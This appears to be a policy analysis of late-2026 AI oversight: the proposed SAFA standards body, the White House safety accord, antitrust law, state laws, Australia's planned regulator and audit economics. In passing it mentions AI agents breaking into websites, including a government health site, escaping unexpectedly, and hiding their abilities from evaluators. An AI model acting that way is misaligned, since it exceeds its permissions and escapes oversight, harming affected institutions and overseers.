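The stall probably had more than one cause, and the evidence for each is circumstantial. Opponents of regulation still had influence. In August, while arguing online with Amodei, Sacks attacked the idea of any AI agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which would not adopt the same limits. He was criticising Amodei's agency rather than Hassabis's body, which he had preferred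 in July. But Hassabis's tests could cause the same delays if they became mandatory and the body had too few testers.

The administration had also not decided which agency should be in charge. In May the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had competed to control model testing, and the June order let the NSA decide which models counted. A body under the SEC would have added another agency, which had experience supervising FINRA but not testing software for dangerous capabilities.

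Chinese competition made any delay to American models harder to defend. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hess, by late August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies. A ban would be a far heavier intervention than a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The administration therefore seems to have been less reluctant to intervene in general than to do anything that might slow American developers down.

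## The industry's standards authority, the White House accord and mandatory rules, July to December 2026

After the draft order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up a standards body themselves. Stan reports that the order lacked enough support within the administration. 李 relays an account from unnamed sources that it stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both could be true, since officials who disliked the order could cite the two executives' objections. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

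### What is known about SAFA

The companies have confirmed very little. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. SAFA's name, timetable, functions and candidates all come from unnamed sources in The Information's 24 September report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The sources expected the body to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Some news aggregators have since claimed that SAFA has formally launched, but this is unconfirmed, and by early December the three companies did not appear to have announced a launch or an appointment.

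In 李's account, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. This could be useful because a developer that has promised to test for dangerous capabilities might spend anywhere from an afternoon to a month on the tests.

SAFA would also accredit auditors. AI companies are starting to bring in outside evaluators, but nobody is responsible for deciding which ones are competent. An accreditation scheme could set requirements for evaluators' skills, security and independence, which would make it harder for a developer to hire one that is unqualified or too close to the company.

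The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt it has enough expertise or money to examine increasingly complex models. Some members want to add further tests to CAISI's. This would be sensible if CAISI handled the tests that depend on classified information about weapons and SAFA handled the rest. But if both bodies tested for the same dangers, a developer could publicise whichever result it preferred. CAISI's shortage of money is a weak reason to move its work to an industry body, because Congress could give CAISI more.

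The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include former officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, about becoming chief executive. They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden. The list also included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The working group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

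Two possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people know more about testing frontier models. But SAFA would accredit auditors, and METR could seek accreditation, so Barnes would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors. Christiano would have a similar conflict in any decision about OpenAI or about how to divide testing between SAFA and CAISI.

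Nobody has publicly explained how SAFA would enforce its rules. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but that would punish the auditor rather than a developer that had ignored the auditor's findings. SAFA's founders could put more pressure on the developer by acting together. Google, for example, sells computing power to other AI companies and could refuse to supply one that SAFA had expelled. But if Google did so under an agreement with the expelled company's other competitors, it would probably face an antitrust lawsuit.

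### Why joint safety rules can break competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without considering their benefits. For most others, including most technical standards, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. SAFA would probably be fairly safe from an antitrust challenge if it published a test for biological risks and let each developer decide what to do with the result. It would be much more exposed if its members agreed to release no new model for six months, because a court might see this as an agreement to limit output. Amodei's plan for companies to agree to limit the rate of progress therefore carries more legal risk than his plan for embedded evaluators.

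Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and build unsafe structures. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. Many supporters of an AI slowdown similarly argue that competition is pushing developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. They may be right, but the ruling suggests that they should make that argument to Congress rather than to a judge.

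The White House gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a political reason to cooperate when it told them to reach agreement among themselves, but its encouragement would not protect them legally either. In 1940 the court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. Only Congress could grant immunity, and the oil companies had not obtained it in the way Congress required.

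Courts have also punished the misuse of ordinary safety standards. In the 1970s, volunteers on an ASME boiler committee issued a letter implying that a small company's new safety device was dangerous. One of them worked for the company's main competitor, whose sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable.

Six years later the court considered a dispute over the National Electrical Code. A manufacturer had asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes argued that plastic pipes were a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it, but they won the vote by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the largest steel producer could be liable for the harm to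 its competitor.

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who could write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these companies and would benefit if regulators broke up their alliance. But his complaint is about procedure, and the steel makers lost because of how they had used the association's procedure.

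The three companies can reasonably reply that the first assessments would probably cover mainly their own models, which would be an unlikely way for a cartel to start hurting small competitors. This reply would become weaker as Cohere's models approached SAFA's thresholds, or if hospitals and government agencies began to buy only from developers that SAFA had approved. It also doesn't address the concern that customers could be harmed if the three leading companies agreed to delay their products.

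Open procedures with a right of appeal, like those ANSI requires, would reduce SAFA's legal risk. Under a 2004 law, standards bodies that follow such procedures and notify the antitrust authorities can avoid the usual triple damages. This protection does not extend to participating companies, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

FINRA's legal protection comes mostly from the SEC's supervision. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas broker, Harold Silver, sue the New York Stock Exchange after it had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teleprinter lines to his firms without giving him an explanation or a hearing. No government agency had the power to review the exchange's decision, so the court would not exempt that decision from antitrust law. Courts have since given exchanges more protection where the SEC supervises them. The plan for SAFA copies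 FINRA but leaves out the government supervisor, so SAFA would have less legal protection when it most needed to be firm.

Congress could exempt a particular safety agreement. The exemption would be easier to defend if it covered named dangers, expired after a few years and required officials to attend the meetings. A general exemption would be riskier, because the companies could use discussions of release dates to protect their profits rather than the public.

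### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Huang and Zuckerberg, who had opposed the draft order, signed. The accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had taken much the same position when he rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so he conceded little by signing.

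The accord describes four layers of control within each company. Suppose an AI agent in training tries to break into an outside website. The company's monitoring should detect the attempt, and an internal team should already have checked that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should check this separately. An independent committee of the company's board should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, so two companies' auditors could look for quite different things.

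The wording is also weak. The accord states only that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls. A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks points out in Homeland Security News Wire's commentary *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody can ever prove a breach of such a sentence. The committee must ensure that the agreements it negotiates with companies are effective and that it can verify, monitor and enforce them. The accord's firmest promise is that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices.

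This is slightly unfair, because the accord also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The larger problem is that the companies committed to "robust" controls without defining "robust". A company with one part-time monitor could claim to have met the commitment, and if an outsider disagreed, the text would not settle the dispute.

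### What happens if a signatory fails

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Outlook India adds that the accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. A company that broke its promises would face only pressure from politicians, investors and the public.

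Existing laws might help in a narrow range of cases. Investors could sue a company that falsely told them an independent auditor had approved its controls. But a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the arrangement accurately would probably not be liable.

Officials can also hurt a developer without using the accord, as they did when they restricted Anthropic's models in June. A company that embarrassed Trump by openly abandoning the agreement might reasonably fear similar treatment, or the loss of government contracts. This threat could keep the signatories complying with the accord, but it depends on how officials feel about a company as much as on whether its models are safe.

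### The dates agreed in December

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 3 December members of the force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA (2026) reports the dates the White House announced afterwards.

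By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

These dates improve on the original text because anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, while nobody could have checked whether its controls were "robust". Because six competitors agreed on the deadline, missing it would also be more embarrassing for any one of them.

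But the auditors may begin work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet on the day the standards arrive. An INPO evaluation of a nuclear plant took five or six weeks, even though INPO had years of experience and a settled idea of what good operation looked like. An AI auditor hired on the last day of December would have 31 days before the committees met. The first board reviews will therefore probably examine a company's plans, with little evidence of how well its controls work.

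SAFA might also arrive too late to help. Even if it launched in early January, the companies would already have chosen their auditors, and SAFA would still need time to write its accreditation rules. It might have to judge auditors its founders had hired, and would be under some pressure to approve them.

The two schemes could still fit together. The accord covers Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which helped found SAFA, but it lacks detailed standards. SAFA could supply these if the other signatories trusted it. Zuckerberg's objections to industry-wide coordination suggest that Meta would be hard to persuade, although the accord already commits it to meet the others regularly and set standards with them.

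### What state laws require

Draft state and federal rules also include both internal controls and outside auditors, according to The News International. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 focus on disclosure. California's requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must describe how they use outside assessors but need not hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident.

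These laws give outsiders published commitments to check developers against. If a developer promises in its framework to test its models for biological risks and then skips the test, the state can penalise it. But the state first has to find out, and the developer is unlikely to disclose the breach in its own report.

California legislators have also considered two bills that would cover different parts of an audit system. The original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. Developers would therefore pay for certification to reduce their legal risk. A lenient certifier would provide the same defence as a strict one, so the attorney general would have to reject lenient certifiers.

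AB 1405, introduced in the same year, proposed that auditors enrol with the state before carrying out any AI audit required by state law, and that the public be able to report misconduct by auditors. This would help protect the quality of audits, but would not lead anyone to buy one unless another law made audits compulsory.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia proposes to require more than either state. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate protections that all frontier AI companies must provide if they want to operate in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them. The government acted after OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, sets out six proposed duties.

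A company would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage the serious risks of its models, and publish its safety and security frameworks. It would also have to let independent evaluators examine its models, quickly report incidents to the government, and adapt when the rules changed. The regulator would draw on the technical expertise of the Australian AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant penalties".

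The government has not yet set a starting date or defined "frontier AI company". It also has to decide who counts as an independent evaluator and how much evaluators may see. These decisions could determine whether an evaluation is a thorough inspection or a week of testing through the same interface that customers use.

Companies that have a duty to report incidents may play them down if the regulator can use the reports to fine them. ASRS addressed the same problem for pilots. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended expanding protections that limit how officials can use information a company volunteers. The government has agreed to explore such protections, but its November announcement did not mention them. A rule like the one for pilots would suit Australia. Under it, a developer could avoid a fine for an agent's unexpected escape by reporting it promptly, but would face the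 full penalty if it hid the escape.

Australia also has less leverage than a larger market. A developer that disliked Australia's evaluators could withdraw from the country, and Australians would lose a useful product while remaining exposed to attacks by agents running elsewhere. Several countries acting together would have more leverage. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. Britain wants to use its coming G20 presidency to build a "regulatory coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). If these countries accepted the same evaluation, a developer could undergo it once, and would lose access to all their markets if it refused.

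Britain also hosted a much softer initiative, the Dumfries House Principles. Executives from several of the leading companies attended the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Under the principles, developers and deployers of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms proportionately. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation. An injured person could not rely on them until a court or legislature had decided what a proportionate share was.

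| | Who is covered | Who assesses them | From when | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFA** | Developers above thresholds that SAFA would set; membership rules undecided | Outside testers and accredited auditors, perhaps SAFA itself | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | No powers announced |
| **White House accord** | The six signatories | An internal team and an auditor that each company hires | Auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum standards and board review by 31 January 2027 | No legal penalty |
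| **California's 2025 law** | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside assessor | 1 January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside assessor | 1 January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| **Australia's plan** | All frontier AI companies operating in the country | Independent evaluators, not yet defined | No date set | "Significant penalties", amount not set |

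### How a legal duty creates a market for audits

A company will pay for a voluntary audit only if it expects to gain something, such as customers' trust or cheaper insurance. A law that requires audits gives assessors steady work, so they can hire and train people without worrying that their clients will lose interest next year.

METR has six researchers working inside Anthropic. If all six signatories of the accord wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people with rare skills and no plans to join a developer soon. That number is small for most industries but large for this one. METR and AVERI do not sell audits, so much of the paid work would probably go to other organisations. Accounting and cybersecurity companies have the staff to expand quickly, but less experience of judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

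A legal duty also creates demand for standards. An auditor who must report that a company's controls are adequate needs a definition of "adequate", and would rather cite an established one than defend their own in court. Australia's regulator will need a definition too when it decides what an independent evaluation must include. If SAFA or the Appia Foundation has published usable criteria by then, officials may adopt them simply because they exist. Gomez therefore has good reason to care now about who sits on SAFA's committees.

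Compulsory audits can also reward lenient auditors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs $5 million and that a serious finding delays a launch at a cost of $100 million. A strict auditor makes such a finding for 30 per cent of models and a lenient one for 5 per cent. The developer's expected cost is $35 million with the strict auditor and $10 million with the lenient one. The lenient auditor could raise its fee to $25 million and still cost the developer less. The strict auditor's extra findings would have some value to a developer that feared the cost of an accident, but not to one that mainly wanted a certificate.

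Financial auditing had this problem for decades. American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, which guaranteed accountants plenty of work but did not make them independent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Listed companies must fund the board, and the SEC supervises it.

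SAFA could play a similar role by withdrawing accreditation from lenient auditors. But as planned, it would have no government supervisor, and developers that disliked its decisions might be able to leave. A legislature that made audits compulsory could address this by requiring developers to fund the accreditation body whether or not they were members. It could also let the regulator assign auditors, as in the last phase of ARI's plan. The developer in the example would then pay $5 million whichever auditor it got, so auditors could not win its business by being lenient.
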